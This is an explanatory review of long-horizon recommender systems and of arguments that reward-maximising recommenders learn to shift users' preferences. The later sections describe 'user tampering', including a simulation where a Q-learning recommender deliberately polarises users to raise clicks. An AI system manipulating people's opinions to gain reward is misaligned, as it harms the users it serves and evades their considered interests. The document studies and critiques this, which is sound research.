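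Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. Each time, people's willingness to click drifted towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the direction of the drift to the relevance of the earlier advertisements and the quality of the pages they linked to. People who saw poor advertisements learned to ignore later ones.

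Hohnhold and colleagues ran studies with treatments of about three months, built simple models that predict the learned effect from short-term measurements, and used those models to judge later changes. They used no reinforcement learning. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for long-term effects. It also cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years, which the team describes as good for both users and the business.

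This is strong evidence that exposure to low-quality content changes how people behave later, because the design separates changes in the person from changes in what the person sees. It is less direct evidence about recommendations. People don't use a search engine to see advertisements, so a tabloid video that someone has chosen to watch may have a different effect. The study also measured whether people clicked on advertisements, not whether they stopped using Google.

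### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Clicks can also miss benefits that arrive later. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a Spotify system built on the observation that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. For shows that are new to the user, it ranks each one by

P(the user tries the show) × (1 + expected number of later days with that show)

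Suppose a listener has a 20% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and, after trying it, would return on one later day. The show scores 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4, counting the first day and the return day. A history podcast with a 10% chance of a first listen and six expected return days scores 0.1 × (1 + 6) = 0.7, so it ranks higher, whereas a click predictor would rank the interview show first.

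Spotify already had a model for the first factor. Maystre and colleagues call the second factor "stickiness". To estimate it for each show, they found users who had discovered the show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier. They then fitted a model that uses a user's tastes to predict how many days the user returned to the show in the 59 days after discovering it.

Shows that a user already knows need more care, because someone who listens every morning will probably listen today without any prompting. For these, the system keeps a record of the user's history with each show, made of running averages of past listening over several time scales. The value of a recommendation is then

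[P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not)] × [1 + γV⁺ − γV⁻]

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the expected numbers of future listening days if the user does or does not listen today. The recommendation gets credit only for the difference it makes. Maystre and colleagues tested this version offline but had no live results for it.

The system values each choice as if the existing recommender will make all the others. In reinforcement learning, this is one step of policy improvement, as in YouTube's live test of SlateQ. The system's estimates come from ordinary supervised learning on logged data, and its horizon is 60 days with no discounting.

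In the first live test, Spotify recommended a single podcast to each user on the home screen during one week, then followed users for 60 days. For 37% of users, every version of the system chose the same show. Among the other 63%, the long-term version raised the time spent on the recommended show by 81% and the number of days users listened to it by 32%, even though fewer people tried the show. The median rose by a similar amount, so the increase was not due to a few devoted fans.

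The 81% figure counts only listening to the recommended show, some of which may have replaced listening to other podcasts. A larger test changed the ranking of a whole row of podcasts for nine weeks and measured total podcast listening across the app. In the eighth week, total listening was 1.7% higher than under the short-term ranking. About 5.4% more users had found at least one show they kept listening to, defined as at least two hours of listening spread over three or more days. The gain in total listening took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have underestimated it.

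Spotify's results support long horizons for a different reason than the bait example does. The theory behind the system assumes that users quit the service at a fixed daily rate, regardless of what the system recommends. The improvement comes from valuing repeated listening, not from estimating which recommendations make users leave.

### Rewarding the next visit

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, trains its recommender directly on users' departures and returns. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) starts with a ranker that predicts eight kinds of response, such as watch time, likes and comments. For each request, a reinforcement-learning policy chooses eight weights to combine these predictions into one score per video, and the user receives the six highest-scoring videos.

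The main training signal is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next. If Tᵢ is that gap after session i, the policy learns to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Kuaishou applies the discount only between sessions and sets γ to 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 sessions. That is about five days for someone who opens the app four times a day and nearly three weeks for someone who opens it once a day. The system learns by an actor-critic method, in which one network estimates the future consequences of a choice of weights and another learns to choose weights with better estimates.

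A delayed signal of this kind causes several problems. Public events, weekends and personal habits affect when people return, so Cai and colleagues divide the time a user takes to return by the time they would have predicted for that session. A return after ten hours then counts as good if they expected 20 and bad if they expected five. They train separate policies for very active and less active users, since the first group would otherwise dominate. The policy has often changed by the time the reward arrives, hours or days later, so training gives less weight to examples where the old and new policies differ greatly. Even with these corrections, the signal is too sparse to learn from efficiently by itself, so the policy also optimises immediate engagement, using watch time and interactions.

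In a simulation built from public Kuaishou data, a basic version of the method that considered only the next return brought users back after 2.001 days on average. Also counting later returns, with γ = 0.9, shortened the average to 1.961 days, a 2% reduction. After more than 100 days of the live test, users opened the app 0.45% more often than under the previous method, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The previous method was a general-purpose search for good ranking weights, so the live gain reflects a new way of learning as well as any benefit from the longer horizon.

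Meta has applied similar ideas to recommendations that compete in an auction, where each slot usually goes to the item with the highest immediate expected return. Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, also estimate later engagement and adjust the auction to favour items that increase it. They use temporal-difference learning, which includes the SARSA method used to train SlateQ. Like Spotify's system, theirs improves on the existing policy in a single step. In an A/B test on a service that handles billions of impressions a day, it outperformed the production system on long-term engagement, though the abstract gives neither the size of the gain nor a horizon in days.

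### Measuring a distant outcome early

Spotify's data show how noisy a long-term reward can be. Maystre and colleagues tried to distinguish their short-term and long-term recommendation policies, which they knew to perform differently, by users' total podcast listening over the following 60 days. Even 2.56 million recommendations were not enough. The uncertainty was more than 350 times as large as under their method, which counts only first listens to the recommended show and multiplies them by a separate estimate of later listening. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching that precision would take over 120,000 times as much data. They compare the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health.

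The usual remedy is a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Doctors use blood pressure this way in trials of drugs meant to prevent heart attacks. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) gives the example of using current clicks, likes and activity to predict how active a user will be in a year. These early signals are weaker but far less noisy. A surrogate can replace the later outcome completely, or it can help estimate outcomes that have not yet been observed. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) treats early signals as imperfect indicators of the final reward, so the system can start learning before the full outcome is known.

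*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) explains that replacing a long-term outcome entirely with early measurements requires a strong assumption, that those measurements together capture a change's full long-term effect. If a new ranking makes people save more images but slowly erodes their trust, a prediction based on saves will be wrong. This is hard to check in ordinary logs, because people with more free time both save more today and return more next month. Sigerson and colleagues report that, compared with a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, several standard non-experimental methods for estimating long-term effects gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign.

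A surrogate can also become unreliable once a platform starts to optimise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it may no longer predict day-60 activity. Many participants preferred the simplest option, which is to measure the final metric itself early, such as return visits in the first week.

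Pinterest's 2026 work shows that surrogates can be valuable but fragile. To find good ones, Wang and colleagues studied people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team looked for behaviour that preceded this change. Saving images and following one image to related ones predicted it well. Clicking on many images also seemed to predict it, but the association became negative once the team adjusted for how many images each person had seen.

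They then trained supervised rankers to predict the useful kinds of behaviour. Rewarding images that led to later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, and rewarding deeper sessions raised weekly active users by 0.1%. Another signal penalised images that people opened and abandoned within a second. Overall results on the home feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that retention was falling among less active users. A quick exit meant something different for them, and the problem went away when the team lowered their threshold to half a second.

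"Long-term" therefore covers very different spans of time:

| System | How far ahead the training target reaches | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Google search advertising | Effects learned over about three months | No |
| Spotify podcasts | 60 days | One improvement step, with supervised estimates |
| Kuaishou | About 20 sessions | Yes |
| Meta auctions | No figure in days | Yes, with one improvement step |
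| Pinterest downstream rewards | The rest of the session or day | No |

The targets of Pinterest's rankers cover at most the current day, and only an observed correlation links them to retention weeks later. Of the recommenders in the table, Spotify's has the longest target stated in days and estimates it with supervised learning.

### When a recommender broadens someone's tastes

If a longer horizon encourages a recommender to change what people like, some of those preference shifts may be welcome. Few people would call it a harm, for example, when someone hears jazz for the first time through a recommendation and comes to love it.

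In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to encourage this kind of discovery. They modified the REINFORCE recommender that Google had introduced in 2019, multiplying the return by four whenever a user responded well to an item from a topic absent from the user's activity over the past week. They left the return unchanged when the user ignored an unfamiliar item. They call the combination of surprise and relevance "serendipity".

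For comparison, they also trained a version that simply spread its recommendations more evenly. In offline tests, the two versions reached almost the same topic diversity, but the first produced about 19% more serendipity than the original, while the second produced less because more of its unfamiliar items were irrelevant.

The same difference appeared in live tests on a platform with billions of users. Spreading recommendations more evenly did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of user enjoyment. Rewarding successful discoveries, where a person responded to something new, did, and the benefit grew over six weeks. People also returned on more days.

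Pinterest has a similar reward, which doubles the weight of training examples in which someone engages with an image unlike any of their established interests. In a live test, saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%, and the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of interest rose by 0.18%.

Neither experiment shows how many of these interests were new to the person. Google's test counted a topic as new after a week without any activity in it, so a keen gardener who watched a gardening video after eight days without one would be counted as having found a new interest. Some of the apparent broadening must be people returning to old interests. The rewards also favour only new interests that produce engagement, and someone may discover an interest they would rather not have. Still, a safeguard that prevented every preference shift would also prevent the discoveries people are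 glad of, so critics of long horizons have to explain which shifts are harmful and why.

### Returning to things one regrets

The main objection to using retention as a goal is that people return to things they wish they used less. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have enjoyed the crisps, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right. The host's mistake is to infer what people want from what they do, and even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can make the same mistake.

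Their model divides a person into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats system 2's judgement as the person's real interest. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the person moves on to the next item without reflecting. Items have an average value v while system 2 wants more and no value afterwards. Consuming each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.

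System 2 wants 1/(1−q) items on average. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps the person there for another p/(1−p) items. The net benefit of a session is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so that the person wants ten items, and suppose the platform moves towards content with more impulsive appeal:

| Impulsive appeal, p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
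|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 15.7 if the user visits | −0.7 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions get 40% longer while the benefit falls by 80%. When p reaches 0.85, a visit does more harm than good. A user thinking with System 2 foresees this and stops visiting. This is how the model explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Platform researchers have a reasonable reply, and the model supports part of it. System 1 decides whether to watch one more video, but system 2 decides whether to visit at all, so return visits are a better guide to a person's considered judgement than clicks or session length. A recommender trained on session length alone would keep raising p, while one that counted future visits would lose reward when the user left. The long-running tests also support the reply. Facebook and YouTube eventually gained activity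 by showing less low-quality material, and Facebook found that sending people only the most relevant notifications reduced time on the service at first but increased it after a year.

But users may keep returning even when they benefit very little. In the example, the user keeps visiting as long as the net benefit is above zero, so a platform that maximised total long-run engagement would push p to just under 0.83. Sessions would then last almost 15 items and give the user almost no net benefit. Real users differ, and some would leave earlier, which would give the platform a reason to keep p lower. Those who stayed could still benefit much less than the service would allow.

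The reply also depends on people reflecting before they visit, which they often don't do. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction, but Kuaishou's reward is highest for people who return soonest, including someone who opens the app in every idle moment and regrets it later. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. While those people were still using it, retention metrics would have counted them as successes.

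Later visits can be a better target than clicks, but they do not measure welfare. The difference is hardest to detect in behavioural data when people keep returning to something they would rather use less, because their logs look like those of satisfied users. To distinguish the two groups, a platform needs other information, such as users' own reports.

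## The case that long horizons reward changing the user

A recommender whose reward includes later visits loses reward when it drives people away. It also gains reward from anything that makes people click more later, including a change in what they like. Stuart Russell and others argue that long-horizon recommenders therefore have an incentive to make users easier to satisfy, while a myopic recommender gains only by satisfying users' current preferences.

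### Why an easier user is worth more

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers social media algorithms that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items in the feed. He argues that an algorithm can raise click-through more by changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable than by just showing people things they like to click. He suggests that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, though he allows that some kind of article may appeal just as reliably to die-hard centrists.

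A recommender system has to guess what a user wants, so it can get more clicks from a user who is more predictable. Suppose a user wants football on half of all days and cooking on the other half, and clicks only on the topic of the day. A system that cannot tell the days apart gets a click half the time. If the user comes to want football every day, the system can get a click every time by showing football. Predictability alone does not produce clicks, however, since a user who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable.

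Later versions of the argument refer to users who are easier to satisfy. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell warns that a machine could gradually make people's preferences easier to satisfy by subtly influencing their environment, much as culture and propaganda make people more compliant with those in power. Carroll, Russell and colleagues suggest that some preferences bring more engagement because there may be more content to match them, or because strong tastes may lead people to engage more than mild ones do.

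The argument depends on four premises: some users yield more reward than others, recommendations can make people more like the users who yield more, training credits a recommendation for what users do later, and the algorithm learns the link between the recommendation and that later behavior.

*Human Compatible* does not state the third premise. Without it, the algorithm gains nothing by changing the user, so the argument applies only to systems that maximise clicks over time. WIRED's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), an opinion piece that Russell wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, comes closer to stating it. The piece blames "adaptive reinforcement learning" and designers who assumed that human tastes are fixed. But reinforcement learning can also have a horizon of one step, so naming it is not enough to establish the premise.

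Russell also makes claims about the consequences of this incentive. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among them, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In a later statement to the US Senate, Russell included the gradual modification of people's "preferences and personalities" among the risks from existing AI systems. An argument about incentives cannot support these claims, because it doesn't show how much recommenders have actually changed people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this influence occurs in practice.

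### A topic that grows on people

A small example shows how the horizon changes the best choice. Suppose a platform shows one of two topics at each step. The probability that users click topic A stays at 0.5. For topic B, it starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each time the topic is shown, up to 0.8.

| Steps | Expected clicks if the platform shows only A | Expected clicks if it shows only B |
|---|---|---|
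| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A myopic recommender that knows these probabilities always shows A, but always showing B brings in 30% more clicks over ten steps. B brings in 0.3 fewer clicks than A over the first two steps and has made up the loss by the fifth. Mixing the topics does not help, because each showing of B makes the next one at least as valuable.

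With discounting over an unlimited future, the return from A is 0.5/(1−γ). The return from B is

[0.3 + 0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)] / (1−γ)

B is therefore better when γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ is greater than 2, which requires γ above about 0.71. That value of γ corresponds to an effective horizon of only about three and a half steps.

The threshold is so low because users come to like B so quickly. If each showing raised the click probability by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the topics would tie at 41 steps, and γ would have to exceed about 0.96, an effective horizon of roughly 24 steps. A recommender would also need far more data to detect such a small effect.

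The recommender must also be able to learn the better plan. This is harder for systems such as SlateQ and Spotify's podcast recommender, which value each recommendation by what follows it under the existing recommender. Suppose the existing recommender always returns to A after showing B. Showing B once then yields 0.2 fewer clicks than showing A and brings no later benefit, because users never see B again. Without discounting, a first showing of B gets more credit than A only if the existing recommender then shows B at least three more times.

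Nothing in these numbers indicates whether the change is good for the user. B could be conspiracy videos or chamber music.

### The "long-term addiction machine"

The best-known press account of this danger is the New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), in which Kevin Roose tells the story of Caleb Cain, a young man who spent years watching far-right videos on YouTube. Roose describes YouTube's REINFORCE recommender as "a kind of long-term addiction machine". In his account, an earlier recommender kept offering people videos like those they had already watched, which eventually bored them. Google's researchers then turned to reinforcement learning to find recommendations that would expand people's tastes and keep them watching.

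Roose drew on a February 2019 conference talk by Minmin Chen, the lead author of the REINFORCE paper. Chen called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. "We can really lead the users toward a different state", she said, contrasting this with recommending familiar content.

A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that it was the most successful launch. He said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias towards popular videos. YouTube officials also denied that the recommender steered people to extremes. They said that in internal tests, viewers of an extreme video received more moderate recommendations on average, but they declined to share the data.

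The published research partly supports both accounts. The corrections that Chen and colleagues tested fit YouTube's explanation of the gains, but the return also rewarded any change in viewers that kept them watching. That return covered only 4 to 10 hours, which is short for something called "long-term".

Chen's remark about a "different state" is also ambiguous. She may have meant the user state in the technical sense, which changes whenever someone watches something new, whether or not their preferences change.

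Cain's story is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. According to the Times, his transformation was complete by November 2016. If REINFORCE was the most successful launch of the two years before February 2019, YouTube is very unlikely to have introduced it before 2017. In 2018, YouTube began recommending videos by left-wing creators to Cain, and these helped change his mind again.

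WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019) explains that Roose looked into YouTube because online extremists named it most often when he asked how they had become radicalised. Their accounts can suggest how a recommender might contribute to radicalisation, but not how common this is, because they leave out everyone who saw similar recommendations and did not become an extremist.

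### Tracing the incentive through a user's opinions

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) state the argument more precisely using a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of how the parts of a decision problem affect one another. Squares are decisions, circles are variables in the world, and diamonds are rewards. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the item at the arrow's start affects the one at its end. An arrow into a square shows what information is available for the decision.

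In the simplest diagram of a recommender, the recorded state Sₜ and the recommendation Aₜ determine the next state, Sₜ₊₁. The reward Rₜ comes from comparing the two states. For example, the recommendation has succeeded if Sₜ₊₁ contains one more click than Sₜ.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two imaginary students to show what this diagram leaves out. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

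To represent the difference, they add a hidden variable, θ, for the user's interests and opinions. One new arrow runs from these opinions to the next recorded state, because opinions affect clicks. Another runs from each recommendation to the user's later opinions, because what people read can change their minds. Together, the arrows create this path:

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

An article (Aₜ) changes the user's opinions by the next step (θₜ₊₁). The new opinions affect whether the user clicks on the next article. The system records whether the user clicks (Sₜ₊₂) and receives a reward for a click (Rₜ₊₁).

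There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it lies on a path from a decision to a reward, so the decision can change the expected reward by changing that variable. The user's opinions lie on such a path. The diagram also contains a path that designers want the system to use, Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ, in which the recommendation gets a click by suiting the user as they already are.

The diagram also shows why the horizon matters. A recommendation can affect rewards through the user's opinions only from Rₜ₊₁ onward, so training that counts only Rₜ creates no incentive to change those opinions. Any γ above zero creates that incentive, though it may be very weak.

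An instrumental control incentive establishes only that influencing a variable could raise a system's expected reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that the system has an *instrumental goal* if it can influence the variable in a way that actually raises its expected reward. The diagram does not show whether a system has such a goal, because its arrows do not indicate how large the effects are.

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward functions will work for recommenders that change users' opinions, because those opinions are part of the environment, not the reward function.

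### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. They separate the possibility of tampering from its occurrence:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions at one or more points in time.
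- A system *exploits* tampering if its learned policy makes a different recommendation, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

In the two-topic example, the click probability for B stays at 0.3 in the comparison world, and a recommender trained there shows A. When γ is 0.9 and users become more likely to click B as they see more of it, tampering is learnable. The recommender exploits tampering if it learns to show B, but not if it never discovers this effect and keeps showing A. These definitions roughly match the distinction Krueger and colleagues draw between an incentive that is present and one that a learner pursues.

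The definition of exploitation compares behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether an algorithm "intends" to manipulate. It can identify a policy that takes its influence on users into account, but it cannot distinguish harmful influence from harmless or welcome influence. Suppose clickbait gradually makes people lose interest in everything on the platform, and a recommender learns to avoid clickbait for that reason. In the comparison world, clickbait would not have this effect, so the same training would produce a recommender that shows clickbait. The definition therefore counts the recommender that avoids clickbait as exploiting user tampering.

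It is also difficult to apply outside a simulation, because a platform cannot observe users whose preferences do not respond to what they see. The platform would have to rely on a model of how such users would behave.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

To test whether an algorithm would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political news feed. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a reward of 1 for every click. Each of the five users starts with a different set of click probabilities:

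| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Seeing an article from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side. Each such article multiplies that probability, which is capped at 0.75, by a random factor that is above 1 on average. This rule simplifies research findings that large amounts of opposing political content can increase polarisation. The recommender's state contains only the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number the user has clicked, not the user's opinions.

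Polarising a user can increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's click probability for left-wing articles by 20%. A recommender that shows only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average over 30 steps. If it starts with four right-wing articles, it gets only 0.4 clicks from those, but the user then clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.75. It gets 19.5 clicks from the other 26 recommendations, for a total of 19.9. If an episode lasted four steps or fewer, showing even one right-wing article would reduce the total.

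Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state and updates the estimates from experience. They set γ to 0.999, so a click on the last recommendation counts for about 97% as much as a click on the first. Large platforms would need a neural network instead of a table, but the researchers chose the simpler method because it provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might have converged to a safe policy even if tampering produced a higher return.

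They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it followed a plan with three overlapping phases:

1. Mostly in the first quarter of the episode, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses revealed which side they were on.
2. Mostly in the second quarter, it showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. Mostly in the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click.

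It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose click probabilities do not respond to recommendations, it skipped the polarising phase and kept close to the user's initial preferences. The three phases also appeared with users who were not in the training, including some with more extreme views. When Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the recommender consistently learned the same plan, with small variations.

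### How much the simulation proves

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, so its results provide no evidence that real recommendations polarise people. They acknowledge that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified and that they wanted to see whether an algorithm would exploit such an effect if it existed. It was close to guaranteed to do so, because the rules made polarising users profitable and Q-learning converges to the most profitable policy.

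The result still adds to the diagram because the algorithm learned from clicks alone, without any description of users' opinions, to identify the user's side first and then give up clicks for several steps. The centrist is a useful check because a recommender that showed unpopular content for some other reason, such as a training fault, would probably have done the same with the centrist.

The setting is also tiny, with three sources, five users and 30 steps. Simulated users' opinions change only in response to recommendations, and nobody leaves, however many unwelcome articles they see. On a real platform, a user shown several articles in a row from the other side might close the app, which would make the recommender lose much more reward in the second phase. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for tests with more varied content, more complex users, more realistic effects and neural-network methods.

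The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the horizon either. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with one that chose sources at random and with a simple baseline, but not with the same algorithm trained at γ = 0. The case that the long horizon caused the behaviour therefore depends on the argument that showing an article the user will probably ignore makes sense only if later clicks count.

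The baseline shows sources at random for the first third of the episode and then always shows the one with the highest click rate so far. It isn't designed to polarise users, yet its total reward was similar to the trained recommender's.

Critics of long horizons can find this result worrying. The algorithm repeatedly learned to tamper even though a crude alternative did about as well, so an optimiser may adopt manipulation even when it gains little by it. A platform that compared the two recommenders only by clicks would see little difference and might never notice the tampering. But if other policies can perform almost as well, preventing deliberate tampering might reduce engagement only slightly.

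To defenders of long-horizon recommenders, the same result suggests that the incentive to change users may be weak. If a carefully planned strategy gains little over a simple rule, a real recommender might never learn it from noisy logs, where Q-learning is no longer guaranteed in practice to find the best policy. A rise in engagement from a long-horizon system also would not be good evidence of manipulation, since other strategies can produce similar totals.

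However, some of the baseline's reward probably comes from users it polarised by accident, even though it never plans beyond the next click, so it does not show that a platform can get as much reward while leaving its users' opinions alone. Its ten random choices include more than three opposing articles on average for a left-wing or right-wing user. With the illustrative figure of 20%, three such articles would raise the strong-left user's click probability for left-wing content from 0.4 to about 0.69. The baseline then shows this user mostly left-wing articles and benefits from the higher click probability.

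## The case that horizon is not the main cause of shifts

The third view is that accidental influence matters more than planned influence. The simple baseline in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is an example of accidental influence. Recommenders that optimize only for immediate reward (γ = 0) can narrow what people see and strengthen their existing preferences. A company can also end up selecting for influence over its users even if none of its models optimizes for future reward.

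### How a feed narrows without a plan

Suppose a feed starts with equal amounts of football and cooking. A user clicks on 50% of the football items and 40% of the cooking items. Every week the platform retrains its recommender, which then divides the feed in proportion to the previous week's clicks.

In the first week the user clicks on five football items for every four cooking items, so football fills 56% of the feed in the second week. More football then brings more football clicks, and the ratio of football to cooking grows by a quarter with each retraining. If exposure also strengthens interest, the feed narrows faster. The last column below shows this case, with the click rate for football rising by one percentage point a week and the rate for cooking falling by one.

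| Times retrained | Football's share if tastes stay fixed | Football's share if tastes follow the feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 5 | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |

The recommender shows more of what the user clicked, exposure strengthens the user's interest in it, and retraining on the new clicks narrows the next feed. None of these steps requires an objective that includes future clicks.

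This loop is a simpler explanation for extreme content than Russell's. In a comment on zdgroff's Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), reallyeli suggested that extreme political content may just get the most clicks, and that seeing it makes people more radical in a self-reinforcing cycle. The commenter guessed that training would select the same model even if extreme content did not make anyone more predictable. Nobody in the discussion had data to test this. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence that real feeds narrow in this way as mixed, partly because papers define the problem differently.

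### When interests run to extremes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) worked out when repeated exposure drives an interest to an extreme. They represent a person's interest in an item as a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike, which can change each time the item appears. The interest is *weakly degenerate* if it is certain to move beyond any given distance from its starting point, even if it keeps coming back. It is *strongly degenerate* if it is certain to eventually stay beyond any given distance.

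They prove that these conditions are sufficient if the system keeps showing the item forever:

- For weak degeneracy, there must be some level of interest above which each showing has a chance of raising the interest further, and below which each showing has a chance of lowering it further.
- For strong degeneracy, each change must also be limited in size, and strong likes and dislikes must grow stronger on average, by at least a fixed amount per showing.

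An interest that rose or fell on the toss of a coin would be weakly degenerate, so weak degeneracy is little evidence that exposure reinforces interests. The conditions for strong degeneracy do describe reinforcement, because under them someone who already likes an item a lot comes to like it more each time it is shown.

A simpler version without chance shows why people's reactions matter so much:

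μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If k is positive, the interest moves exponentially away from a balance point at −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, it returns to that point. With b = 0 and k = 0.05, an interest of 1 grows to about 11.5 after 50 showings, and with k = −0.05 it fades to about 0.08. In this model, the recommender can speed up or slow down the drift by choosing how often to show an item, but it cannot change k.

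Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues then simulated a user who saw five items at a time, out of 100, for 5,000 steps. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring the item changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. They compared five recommenders:

| Recommender | Items it shows | How fast interests moved away from their starting point |
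|---|---|---|
| "Optimal Oracle" | Those for which clicks increase interest most | Fastest by far |
| "Oracle" | Those the user likes most now | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Those with high estimated click rates, with some exploration | Third |
| UCB | The same, but with every new item tried first | Fourth |
| Random | Any | Slowest |

The myopic Oracle is given the user's current interests exactly and recommends items to match. Its feed still soon narrowed to five items, as did every feed except the random one, which supports the third view. But the Optimal Oracle, which maximises long-run clicks, pushed interests to extremes much faster, so horizon also mattered a great deal in this simulation.

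### Narrower behaviour with unchanged tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) held users' tastes fixed to isolate the effect of retraining. In each round, 100 simulated users each chose one item, based on their own tastes and the order in which the system listed the items. Ten new items arrived every round. The paper measured the similarity of two users' choices as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. It compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew how much each user would value every item.

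Recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, made similar users' choices slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, but the difference then faded. When the recommenders were retrained every round for 90 rounds, all except a random one made similar users' choices more alike than the ideal one did. This difference kept growing without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value had generally become more like their nearest neighbour.

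The simulation shows homogenised behaviour rather than a preference shift, since the users' tastes didn't change. Repeated retraining made the homogenisation last, which points to a cause other than γ.

### Myopic learners inside a longer loop

Krueger and colleagues show how selection among myopic learners can favour influence that their training does not reward. They study *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that a system's behaviour causes in its own input data. For a recommender, this could be a change in who uses the service or in what those people like. An incentive to cause such a shift can stay hidden under one training method and appear under another.

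The main example is *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each copy can be entirely myopic between these selections.

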